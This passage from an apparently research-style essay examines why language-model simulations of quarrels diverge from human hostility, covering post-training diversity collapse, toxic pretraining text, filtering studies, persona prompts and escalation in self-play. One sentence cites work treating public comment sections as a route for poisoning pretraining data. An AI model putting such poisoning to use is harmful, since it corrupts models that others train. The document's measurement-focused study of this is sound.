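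Half the spread disappeared during training on examples, even though this training uses log loss, which should make a model cover the whole range. This happened because the model learns to cover the range of its *new* examples. If each instruction comes with only one answer, the loss is smallest when the model gives that answer all its probability. Examples that include many different human answers can have the opposite effect, as with Chiron, which its developers trained to reproduce human variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can bring variety closer to the target, whether it starts too low or too high, and that some models end up too varied. The direction of the error depended on the model and the dataset.

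In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 texts for each prompt, measured how much they differed in meaning, and averaged the results over 15 tasks. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity.

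| Version of Olmo 3 | Change from training on examples | Change from preference training | Change from reward training | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none given | none given | −7 | 93 |

The Think version learned from worked answers by only two other models, which probably explains why its replies lost variety early. Instruct learned from a wider mix of sources and lost more variety during preference training. RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reward training, hardly lost any. This is only weak evidence against the theory as it applies to rewards based on raters' taste, because RL-Zero's rewards mostly checked things like correct answers and working code.

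Measuring variety of wording would not have revealed the collapse. In the story-writing task, the Think version's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A model could likewise insult everybody in different words each time, and a researcher who only counted repeated phrases would not notice that every reply was an insult.

Whether narrowing harms an imitation depends on how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions on questions from 20 datasets, using a scale where 100 is a perfect prediction of the human distribution and 0 is no better than giving every answer equal probability. Where people nearly all agreed, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew (correlation −0.94) and became a loss at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, where 0 means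 everyone agrees and 1 means the answers are evenly split. For a two-way choice, 0.8 is a split of about 76 to 24, so the seventy calm replies and thirty insults would fall just on the side where tuning does harm.

The comparison probably makes the tuned models look better than they are, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to state percentages. GPT-4o could state a 70/30 split correctly and still answer A every time.

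*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared written answers from three base models and their tuned versions. Each model answered each of 59 questions about economic issues 100 times in its own words, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. About 25 to 27 in 100 of the base models' answers would have had to change category to match the human distribution. For the tuned models it was 37 to 46, even though the researchers ran them at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety.

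The tuned models also exaggerated the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. Of these results, the exaggeration comes closest to the idea that a model could caricature people's hostility. A tuned model might turn "slightly more irritable than average" into "always furious", but it might equally turn "slightly calmer" into "never cross", so the average over many personas could stay the same.

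Narrow training can also make a model harder to redirect. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group. The models soon took the trained side by default. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to. On most of the questions where they couldn't switch sides, they also failed to recognise which answer belonged to which side. The researchers then briefly trained the fully trained versions of one model, Llama 3.1, to recognise both sides. Recognition and the ability to take either side both rose from near zero to over 90%, and the default stayed largely in place. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the loss of recognition made the models harder to redirect. A model trained hard towards politeness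 might similarly fail to play an angry person. In a simulated quarrel, it would then appear milder than people for a reason that has little to do with the quarrel itself.

### Running the checkpoint test

To find out how post-training affects hostility, a researcher can give the same quarrels to successive checkpoints of one open model family. For Olmo 3 Instruct, these are the base model and the checkpoints after training on examples, then preference training, then reward training. Preference training updates the model directly from pairs of replies and targets the same optimum as reward training with a KL penalty. The Instruct version started from the example-trained Think model, so the researcher should test that checkpoint too.

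She uses fixed transcripts, a temperature of 1 and no truncation. The existing studies are a poor guide here, since Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6 and Grief-Albert and colleagues ran only the tuned models at 1.5. For every checkpoint and quarrel, she records the average hostility, the share of hostile replies and the standard deviation, along with the same figures for people. She has to calculate the standard deviation within each quarrel, because a model that always insults in half the quarrels and never in the others would show a large spread overall despite having none within any single quarrel.

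The optimal-policy formula suggests a way to separate narrowing from politeness. If calm and hostile replies are each a single choice, then

ln(odds of hostility after training) = γ × ln(odds before) + *c*

where γ is the power that sharpening applies and *c* reflects the raters' preference. The researcher plots one point per quarrel and fits a line. A slope above 1 indicates sharpening, and a negative *c* indicates training for politeness. In the invented table of hostile shares, γ was 2 and *c* was −ln 10, or about −2.3. When there are many wordings of each kind of reply the line is only approximate, because stock insults can gain from sharpening even where calm replies are the majority.

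Sampling error in the "before" figures flattens the line and can hide sharpening. A share of 30% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points with 50 replies per quarrel, and about 3 with 200. The log odds are infinite when all or none of the replies in a quarrel are hostile, so she should add 0.5 to each count of hostile and non-hostile replies before calculating them.

| Result | What it suggests |
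|---|---|
| The base model already shows the whole excess | The cause is the training text or the prompt |
| Hostility rises where it was already common and falls elsewhere | Post-training sharpened the model's existing tendencies |
| The odds of hostility fall by a similar factor in every quarrel | Post-training made the model more polite |
| Hostility rises even where the base model was mostly calm | Post-training may reward hostile replies, or favour stock insults |

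The second result is evidence of excess hostility only if the tuned model's share of hostile replies is also higher than the human share. If the base model insults people less often than humans do, tuning could make it more hostile and bring it closer to human behavior.

Released checkpoints differ in their data as well as their training method, so comparing them can show where a change appears but not what caused it. A researcher with enough computing power can train several versions on the same preferences and vary only β. If narrowing causes the excess, the excess should grow as β falls. She could also use Slocum and colleagues' method, which splits the KL penalty into one part for variety and another for closeness to the reference model. Increasing the weight on variety acts like raising the temperature on whole replies. The share of hostile replies should then fall where the standard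 model is mostly hostile and rise where it is mostly calm.

Nobody outside the company can run these checks on a closed model. A weaker substitute is to ask the model for five possible replies with a probability for each, then draw one using those probabilities. In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity with this kind of prompt. If the method also brings the hostility of the model's replies closer to that of people's, narrowing is a plausible cause of the difference. But the new prompt may also change how the model interprets the request, so the result is only suggestive.

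### Getting comparable replies from a base model

A base model would only continue an instruction such as "reply as this driver", so it needs a different kind of prompt. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave their base models an interview transcript that ended where the participant was about to answer, and used an earlier question and answer from the same interview to describe the participant. For a quarrel, the equivalent is a script with the speakers' names that ends just after the name of the person who should reply.

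Tuned models normally get their instructions in a special chat format instead of the plain script, which creates a difference between checkpoints that is unrelated to training. The researcher should run the tuned checkpoints both ways. If the excess appears only in the chat format, the format or the instruction may be producing it.

Base models may also finish the driver's reply and carry on with the other person's, so she has to cut the text at the next speaker's name. Even then, some replies will be unusable. In the opinion study, 79% to 87% of the base models' answers could be matched to a category, depending on the model. Discarding the unusable replies can bias the comparison. If 80% of the replies are usable and 30% of those are hostile, the true hostile share could be from 24% to 44%. Tuned models often refuse to write insults, and she should count refusals separately from calm replies.

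Nonsensical replies also widen a base model's spread. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss in diversity remained when they counted only correct outputs. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss was a real narrowing of the good answers. On one programming test, only 38% was, and the rest came from the model making fewer mistakes. Since a quarrel has no correct answer, human raters who don't know the source can instead mark which replies make sense in context. A researcher can then calculate the spread with and without the replies that don't.

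## Hostile writing in the training data, and how to test its influence

If a base model is more hostile than people, its training text may be the reason. Training pushes the model to reproduce the frequencies in that text. If the text is more hostile than people usually are to one another, even a model that matched it perfectly would be too hostile.

Training text could be more hostile than ordinary conversation because the people who write the most are unusually hostile, or because people write down their worst arguments and not the milder ones. Developers then filter the text, which can change how much of it is hostile. A quarrel in the prompt also makes the model rely mostly on what it learned from other quarrels, which may be very unlike the rest of the training text.

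### A few people write much of the text

In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked Americans what percentage of Reddit users had posted a severely toxic comment, and compared their guesses with 18 months of data from the site. The average guess was 43%, but only 3.1% of active accounts had posted a comment that scored at least 0.9 on Perspective API's severe toxicity scale. With a cut-off of 0.5, the figure was 33.1%, so many more people are sometimes rude than post the worst abuse.

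That 3.1% of accounts wrote 33.3% of all the comments on Reddit, toxic and harmless together. This matters because a model learns from comments and not from a head count of users. If 3 people in 100 write ten comments each and the other 97 write one each, the three supply 30 of the 127 comments, or about 24%. The real imbalance was larger. On average, each of the toxic accounts wrote

(33.3 ÷ 3.1) ÷ (66.7 ÷ 96.9) ≈ 16

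times as much as each of the others.

These figures don't show that prolific users are ruder per comment, because anyone who writes a lot has more chances to be counted. If every comment on the site had the same 0.1% chance of being severely toxic, an account with 1,000 comments would have a 63% chance of posting at least one, while an account with ten comments would have a 1% chance.

Kim and Noh (2026), in *Disproportionate Voices*, avoided this problem by measuring the share of each group's comments that were hostile. They collected 260 million comments from Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform, and ran a classifier on a sample. Among the most active 1% of users, 60% of comments were uncivil or hateful, compared with 39% among the least active 40%. The most active tenth of users wrote half of all the comments. (Kim and Noh collected only the most visible top-level comments,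 so these are mostly reactions to the news, not replies to insults.)

A gap of that size would make a corpus only slightly more hostile than its writers. Suppose the three heavy writers in the example are hostile in 60% of their comments and everyone else in 39%. The average person is then hostile in 39.6% of their comments, and 44% of the text is hostile. If everyone else were hostile in only 5% of their comments, the average would be 7%, and 18% of the text would be hostile. Heavy writers can therefore distort a corpus badly only if they are far more hostile than the rest.

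### Are people nastier online, or are nasty people easier to see?

The psychologist John Suler gave the best-known account of why online writing might be harsher than speech. Suler (2004), in *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, lists six factors that loosen people's restraint:

- Other people don't know who they are.
- Nobody can see them.
- They don't have to face an immediate reaction.
- They come to hear the other person as a voice in their own head.
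- Life online can feel like a game with its own rules.
- Signs of status and authority are missing.

The same factors can make people kinder and more open, which Suler calls benign disinhibition. Personality also affects how much someone changes. The article is theoretical and reports no experiment, but some later evidence fits it. *Real Name, Real Face, Real Talk?* (2025), a study of the social network Mastodon, found that users who showed both their name and their face tended to post less toxic content. But this may be because calmer people are more willing to show who they are.

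In eight studies with 8,434 participants, Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, tested whether people behave worse online. They found that hostile people were equally hostile online and offline, and that online discussions may feel nastier partly because more people can see their behaviour. The political scientist Aleena Khan, summarising the research in *Does the Internet Make Us Hostile?*, adds that in two of three samples, people who weren't hostile tended to stay out of political discussions online. Their absence would make the remaining text more hostile even if nobody had changed how they talk.

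According to Aarhus University's *The internet does not turn people into trolls*, hostile people "report" being just as hostile face to face, but people may misjudge or misremember how they behave. The later survey by Bor and colleagues found a link between online and offline hostility. This doesn't rule out disinhibition, because if everyone became somewhat ruder online, the rudest people offline would still be the rudest online.

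If Suler is right, nearly everyone writes more sharply online than they speak, so a model that copied online writing would be too sharp even when playing a mild-mannered person. It should also be too quick to confide and comfort, because the text contains benign disinhibition as well. If Bor and Petersen are right, each person writes online roughly as they talk, but hostile people write too much of the text. Giving every author equal weight in the corpus would then remove much of the excess hostility, though it couldn't add writing from people who never posted. Under Suler's account, most of the excess would remain after reweighting.

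### Which quarrels people write down

People probably record hostile disagreements more often than calm ones, so some selection happens before anyone posts anything. Two drivers who calmly settle a dispute over a parking space leave no transcript, but someone may film a shouting match and post it on YouTube. Novelists and screenwriters need conflict, and reporters rarely cover a polite disagreement. This is conjecture, but the effect could be large. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 disagreements turn hostile, and that people record one in five of the hostile ones but only one in a hundred of the calm ones. The record then contains 20 hostile disagreements and 9 calm ones, so 69% of the recorded disagreements are hostile, compared with 10% of all disagreements.

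Large written records of calm disagreement also exist, such as the pages where Wikipedia editors argue over wording, and these would work against the influence of hostile writing. Nobody can work out the net effect by reasoning alone.

One finding about books is at least consistent with the conjecture. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compared parts of the Pile, a public training corpus from 22 sources. Books had the most profane, toxic and sexual text, even though a classifier also rated their writing as high quality. However, the researchers scored whole documents and didn't separate quarrels from erotica, so the result doesn't show how characters in novels respond to an insult.

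### What filters remove

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. C4 and FineWeb are filtered collections drawn from it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label a million pages from each of the three. The labels distinguished toxic pages, which promote something harmful, from topical pages, which discuss it neutrally.

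| Collection | All toxic pages | Toxic: sexual | Toxic: hate and violence | Topical: hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

The category closest to hostility, toxic pages about hate and violence, is tiny in all three collections. Most toxic pages are about other things, such as pornography, drug sales or extreme dieting. The figures are also rough. On an expert-labelled test set, the method missed 39% of the toxic hate and violence pages, and 27% of the pages it put in that category did not belong there. An ordinary argument in a comment thread might not count as toxic.

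Neutral pages about hate and violence were more than twice as common in the filtered datasets C4 and FineWeb as in Common Crawl, which Mendu and colleagues link to a larger share of news and similar pages. Filters also tend to catch some kinds of hostility and miss others. The original version of C4 left out every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, a rule that removes a friendly page with one swear word but keeps a contemptuous page with none.

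### Why the share among quarrels matters more than the total

A model answering an insult has to predict what follows insults, and the total amount of hostile text in the corpus is a poor measure of that. For example, one corpus of a million passages might contain 1,000 replies to insults, 300 of them hostile, plus 50,000 hostile rants that answer nobody. Another corpus of the same size might contain 1,000 replies to insults, 700 of them hostile, and no rants. The first corpus has about 72 times as many hostile passages, yet a model that learned the replies perfectly would respond to insults with hostility 30% of the time after training on the first corpus and 70% after training on the second. But real models generalise from one kind of text to another, so the rants would probably have some effect.

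For the same reason, a filter can remove most of the hostile text without making a model any calmer in a quarrel. Suppose 1,000 threads open with an insult, and 600 have a hostile reply and 400 a calm one. If a filter responds to the opening insult and deletes 80% of each kind, 120 hostile replies and 80 calm ones remain, so the hostile share is still 60%. If it instead deletes 80% of the threads with hostile replies but only 50% of those with calm replies, the hostile share falls to 37.5%.

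Base models respond strongly to the text that comes before. Mendu and colleagues had six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families continue 10,376 openings taken from web pages. They labelled each opening and its continuation together, and the combined text was toxic 76% of the time when the opening was toxic and 12% of the time otherwise. The first figure is inflated, because a toxic opening could make the whole text toxic even if the model added something harmless. The researchers had also ended each opening at the point where a toxic continuation seemed most likely.

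The study has no human baseline, but one would be easy to add. Each opening came from a real page, so the same classifier could score the page's own continuation as well as the generated one.

### Experiments that changed the training text

The most reliable way to test how a kind of text affects a model is to train models with and without it. Longpre and colleagues did this in 2023 with 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Removing documents with high toxicity scores made the models produce less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising toxicity and answering questions.

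Removing low-quality documents instead increased toxic output. The filter kept pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Books in the Pile were both well written and unusually toxic, so a larger share of text like theirs may be part of the reason. It can't be the whole reason, because Longpre and colleagues found that removing the *highest*-quality documents also increased toxic output.

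They also retrained the model on the Pile, leaving out one type of source each time. The table shows the change in a combined measure of toxic output.

| Source left out | Share of the data removed | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% |
| OpenWeb (a varied collection of web pages) | 6.9% | −5.2% |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1% |
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% |

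It is tempting to conclude that novels make models hostile and social media doesn't, but the evidence is too weak for that. About two thirds of the fall for books comes from one of the three tests in the measure, where the score went from 4.6 to 4.0 with a margin of error of 0.7 or more. The researchers trained each model only once. And leaving out the "social" sources doesn't remove online arguments from the corpus, because web crawls pick up comment sections too. (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, even treat public comment sections as a way to plant text in training data.)

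A more recent experiment added hostile text instead of removing it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ran from 0 to 25%, and they trained two models for each mixture. They had the models continue prompts from two standard sets and scored the continuations for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

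| Model | 4chan share | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 |
| Base | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| After preference training | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| After preference training | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 |

As expected, more 4chan text made the base models more toxic, at least up to a share of 20%. But after preference training, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier for later training to suppress. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers detected toxic text slightly more accurately when they used the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan text.

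So an assistant's hostility or mildness doesn't show how hostile its training text was. Finding out what the training text did requires testing the base model as well as the finished assistant. The experiment doesn't settle what happens in quarrels, because its prompts were passages to continue rather than insults to answer, and because 4chan differs from C4 in topics and slang as well as hostility.

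*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used much smaller models and a better control. BabyLM is a research competition in which people train models on no more than 100 million words, and 3.39% of the sentences in its corpus were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' measured bias. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance about as much but didn't reduce bias to the same extent, so the smaller corpus alone doesn't explain the reduction. Having another model rewrite the toxic sentences politely had surprisingly little effect, possibly because the rewriting introduced that model's own style and biases. The study measured bias rather than hostility, but a test of hostility needs the same control.

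### Comparing the model with people online and face to face

The cheapest test requires no training. If a model is hostile because it has copied online writing, it should match people who argue online and exceed people who argue face to face. Its excess over face-to-face speech splits into two parts:

model − face to face = (model − online) + (online − face to face)

Suppose a model is hostile in 40% of its replies, people online in 36% and people face to face in 22%. Of the 18-point gap between the model and people face to face, 14 points are the difference between people online and people face to face, and only 4 are specific to the model. A researcher should calculate the online figure twice, once averaged over comments and once over authors, to see whether frequent commenters account for the 14-point difference.

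| Result for the base model | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| It matches people online and exceeds people face to face | The model has copied online writing |
| It matches the average comment but exceeds the average author | Heavy writers supplied much of the hostility |
| It exceeds people in both settings | Online writing of this kind can't explain the whole excess |
| It is milder than people in both settings | There is no excess for the training text to explain |

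Assistants have often given the last result, as ChatGPT did in the parking disputes. The table refers to base models because post-training may have hidden what the assistants' base models learned.

The weakness of this test is the human data, since recordings of face-to-face quarrels are scarce and overrepresent the worst ones. In a laboratory, a researcher could give everyone the same provocation and have half of them answer in person and half by anonymous message, but she would need to recruit hundreds of participants. Even a clear result would be only circumstantial evidence that hostile training data influenced the model, because a prompt that looks like a forum thread could make a model write like a forum user even if such threads were rare in its training data.

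### Training small models on controlled mixtures

Li and colleagues varied the total amount of hostile text. A researcher with a moderate budget can directly test whether the share of hostile replies to insults matters more, by varying the two separately across four corpora with the same number of quarrels. In two of them, 30% of the replies to insults are hostile, and in the other two, 70% are. One corpus of each pair also gets a large number of hostile rants, and the other gets the same number of harmless passages.

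She then gives the four base models new quarrels to answer. If the share of hostile replies among quarrels matters, the two models trained at 70% will be more hostile, with or without rants. If instead the total amount of hostile text matters, the two models trained on the rants will be more hostile. The test can also reveal exaggeration, because if a model trained at 30% gives hostile replies 45% of the time at a temperature of 1, the hostility of its training text can't be the full explanation.

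The hostile and calm replies should come from the same forums and cover the same topics. She should select real replies rather than have a model rewrite them, given what happened with the BabyLM corpus.

Each of Li and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or at most 192 processor-hours. Training three models on each of the four corpora would therefore take up to 2,304 processor-hours, or about $7,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. A much cheaper option is to compare the original BabyLM corpus with the detoxified version that its organisers announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). However, the two versions differ in the total amount of toxic text, and the researcher would have to count the quarrels in each herself.

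Small models may not follow an argument well enough to answer it sensibly, and a result at one billion parameters may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. Post-training can also reverse the models' order of hostility, as it did with 4chan. She should give all the models the same post-training and measure their hostility before and after.

### Tracing replies back to the training text

Tracing means starting from a hostile reply and searching for the training text that led to it. This requires access to the model's training corpus, which most companies keep secret, though Olmo's developers have published theirs.

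The simplest method is to search the corpus for long runs of words from the model's hostile replies and from its calm replies to the same provocations, then compare where the matches come from. Without this comparison, finding that half of the matches for hostile replies come from fiction means little, because fiction may supply half of the matches for calm replies too. Each search takes little computation once someone has indexed the corpus, but an index of trillions of words takes a great deal of storage. The method works worst on the hostile replies, which matter most here. A stock insult such as "get a grip" appears in so many documents that a match doesn't identify a source, and an insult the model has put together itself may match nothing.

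Influence estimation can find sources that share no words with the reply. It estimates how much the probability of the reply would change if a particular document had counted slightly more or less in training. This requires calculating how each candidate document would shift the model's parameters, which takes a lot of computation for a large corpus. The estimates for large models are also approximate. To test them directly, researchers can remove the documents with the highest estimates, retrain a small model, and compare it with one retrained after removing the same number of documents at random.

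A third approach is to measure the corpus itself instead of studying individual replies. The researcher finds several hundred exchanges in which one person insults another, and has raters judge whether the answer is hostile. With 500 exchanges, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Suppose 60% of the answers in the corpus are hostile, the base model is hostile 60% of the time, and people in matched situations are hostile 30% of the time. The model would then be matching its training text, and the text would be more hostile than people are. If only 30% of the answers in the corpus were hostile, the researcher would have to look for another cause of the model's extra hostility.

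Rating the exchanges takes little work, but finding them is harder. A search for swear words would find only the quarrels that contain swearing, so a researcher needs a random sample of pages. If one page in a thousand contains a suitable exchange, she has to screen half a million pages to find about 500. That requires a classifier, and its mistakes will affect which quarrels she counts. Developers also often repeat some sources during training, so she has to give those sources the same extra weight.

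## Prompts, personas and earlier turns as a rival explanation

A model's replies depend on the prompt as well as its training and decoding. To simulate an angry driver, a researcher might describe him, paste in some of his old messages and let an argument run for ten turns. Each of these steps can add hostility, even if the model learned from its training text how often people are hostile and decoding leaves that frequency unchanged.

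In real conversations with chatbots, much of the toxicity starts with the user's request. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, read 500 conversations from 2023 that a classifier had scored as toxic, and traced what led to the worst message in each. Usually the user had demanded or provoked it, for example by asking the model to play a pirate and allowing it to insult him. The model rarely produced toxic text unprompted. The sample doesn't show how often models are toxic, because the researchers selected it for toxicity. They also counted sexual and violent content as toxic, along with harassment.

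### Survey answers as standing instructions

Researchers often build personas from surveys. If a man ticks "agree" next to "I lose my temper easily", his answer becomes the line "You lose your temper easily" in the prompt. The survey doesn't record how much the trait matters to him or how often it shows. Because the line is in the prompt for every reply, the model may act on it every time. The simulated man might then lose his temper in every argument, even if the real man does so in only one out of ten.

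*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) measured how strongly personas determine models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each of 14,000 personas built from European Social Survey participants. Among the real people, the facts in the persona explained 19% of the variance in answers. On the same scale, the persona explained 62% with Gemini and 47% with GPT-5-mini. In standard deviations, the differences between personas were about 1.8 times as wide as those between the matching people with Gemini, and about 1.6 times as wide with GPT-5-mini.

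Exaggerating the differences between personas makes irritable ones too irritable and calm ones too calm, but these errors may not cancel out, because the rate of hostile replies can't fall below zero. Suppose half of people are irritable and write hostile replies 16% of the time, while the other half are calm and do so 4% of the time, for an average of 10%. A model that tripled each group's distance from the average would raise the irritable group's rate to 28%. The calm group's rate would fall to 0% rather than −8%, so the average would rise to 14%.

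Small changes in wording can matter. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* reports that, in the Voat simulation, users whose persona specified "no" toxicity wrote more toxic text on average than those with "absolutely no" toxicity. Other parts of a persona may have no effect. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on more than 70,000 answers from a US survey. Adding a persona did not clearly improve the results overall. Results for most questions barely changed, but those for a few questions and some under-represented groups were heavily distorted. A researcher who checks only the overall average could miss a persona that makes one kind of person much too hostile.

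### Taking partisan statements out of personas

The effect of persona wording is clearest in politics. *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test that gave ChatGPT personas from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. ChatGPT rated parties and social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Its average ratings were close to people's, but its Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and it exaggerated party feeling by 10 to 20 points in some cases. Leaving politics out of the personas made many ratings less accurate, so the political statements also carried real information.

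Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, investigated which statements cause the exaggeration. They built personas from the 2020 wave of the same survey. Each persona listed the groups and politicians the respondent had rated 10 or below as things the person hates, and those rated 90 or above as things the person loves. It also stated the person's party ("You are a strong Democrat") and their 2020 vote. The researchers first removed the lists, then also the party, and finally the vote too. Every version kept the person's ideology ("slightly liberal", for example), main political concerns, demographics and hobbies.

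Each persona first answered a questionnaire alone, one question at a time, with no memory of the other questions. The personas then joined a simulated Twitter with 500 users. The simulation ran ten times per setting, for 5,000 steps each time. At each step, one user saw ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. After reposting, the user decided whether to follow the post's author. The main results come from GPT-4o mini. Michailidis and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5.4 mini (in a smaller simulation), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2.

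| Statements removed | Gap in warmth between own party and the other | Traits attributed to each party | Following across party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points wider than among the real respondents | Good ones to own party, bad ones to the other, almost without exception | Almost none |
| Love and hate lists | Matches the real respondents | No change | No change |
| Lists and party | Too narrow | Less one-sided | Largest rise; Republicans near the real-world rate |
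| Lists, party and vote | Too narrow | Less one-sided | Democrats also near the real-world rate |

The lists accounted for the 15-point excess in party feeling, possibly because they came from the same kind of 0-to-100 rating that the questionnaire used. A respondent who had rated a party at 90 was described as someone who "loves" it, and 100 is a natural guess for such a person.

With full personas, every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. Real partisans are unlikely to be unanimous, but the survey had no comparable questions, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown.

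The real-world rate in the last column is 21.5%, the share of connections between US legislators on Twitter that crossed party lines. Among Twitter users who followed politicians, a second comparison group, 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. Neither group represents ordinary users. No version of the persona matched every benchmark. For example, by the time simulated Democrats followed opponents at a realistic rate, the gap in warmth was already smaller than in the survey.

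Each simulated user also had a short public biography that others could read. Removing partisan statements only from these biographies made little difference, so the segregation came mainly from what the model read about its own character rather than about the other users.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the model gives too much weight to whatever the persona mentions. To test this, they added "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. This did not reduce the political division. But as they removed political statements, soccer divided the users more, as expected if the remaining statements gain weight. Soccer never became as divisive as politics, so the model also seems to give some subjects more weight than others, whatever the persona contains.

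The study measured dislike and following, and people can dislike a party without insulting its supporters. Still, a statement about temper could have the same effect as one about party. In the dispute over the basketball jersey, every simulated buyer and seller was given 15 personality adjectives. Rerunning the dispute without the adjectives would show whether they added to the anger the models expressed.

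### Past messages as examples

In the study of election tweets, the longer prompt included 30 of a user's tweets and told the model that they "demonstrate your personality, tone, topics of interest" and style. A model can use such examples in two ways. If 3 of the 30 tweets are insults, they might mean that the user insults people about 10% of the time. They might also mean that insults are what sets this user apart, so a recognisable reply should contain one. Suppose the model puts 70% of its weight on the first reading and 30% on the second, under which it writes an insult 90% of the time. The share of insults is then

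0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34

or more than three times the user's own rate. This would also fit the models' overuse of hashtags and emojis in that study.

An insult can be the right prediction even when most of the examples are calm. If the user's three insults all answered provocations and the other 27 tweets were about the weather, the user insulted everyone who provoked them, and a faithful imitator should insult the next person who does. The researcher should therefore choose examples from comparable situations and show the model the message each one answered.

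### How context can overcome trained restraint

Post-training makes hostile replies less likely, but rarely impossible. In the earlier example, politeness training divided the odds of a hostile reply by ten. This cut the share of hostile replies from 20% to 2% when the base model was usually civil, but only from 95% to 66% when it was usually hostile. A persona or a set of angry examples could move a quarrel from the first case to the second, and the assistant would become hostile even though training still reduced the odds tenfold.

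The restraint may also be weaker when the model plays somebody else. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a theory in which a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A transcript of strangers shouting in a car park calls for other characters, and the manners learned for the Assistant may only partly carry over to them. That paper is about models further trained on harmful material, so applying the theory to prompts is an extrapolation. But *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* suggests that example tweets "can weaken these controls".

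To test whether a persona outweighs the restraint added by post-training or weakens it, a researcher can give a base model and its tuned version the same prompts, with and without the persona. If post-training divides the odds of hostility by the same factor in both cases, the persona has outweighed the restraint. If the factor is smaller with the persona, the restraint has weakened.

### Answering people and answering itself

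In a simulated quarrel, the model often plays both sides, so a small excess in one reply becomes part of the provocation for the next. Suppose that a quarrel opens with a message that raters score at 0.10 for hostility, and that each reply is 10% more hostile than the one before. The tenth reply scores

0.10 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

which is about 2.6 times the opening level. If the model instead argues with a person who always matches its tone, only five of the ten replies add anything, and hostility reaches 0.16. If it answers each message in a fixed transcript of people arguing, its replies stay 10% above the messages they answer, however long the quarrel lasts. A 10% excess that is hard to detect in single replies could therefore become obvious once the model argues with itself.

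Hostility in a simulated quarrel doesn't have to keep growing. If each reply's hostility score is 0.05 plus 0.8 times the previous score, a quarrel that starts at 0.10 rises to 0.23 after ten replies, while one that starts at 0.60 falls to 0.29. Both are approaching 0.25. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) call such a level an attractor in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They passed texts along chains of models, each of which wrote its own version for the next, and found that biases too small to notice in one text could build up along the chain. The pull towards an attractor was stronger for toxicity than for length. Since an attractor can lie below the starting level, long simulated quarrels may also become too mild.

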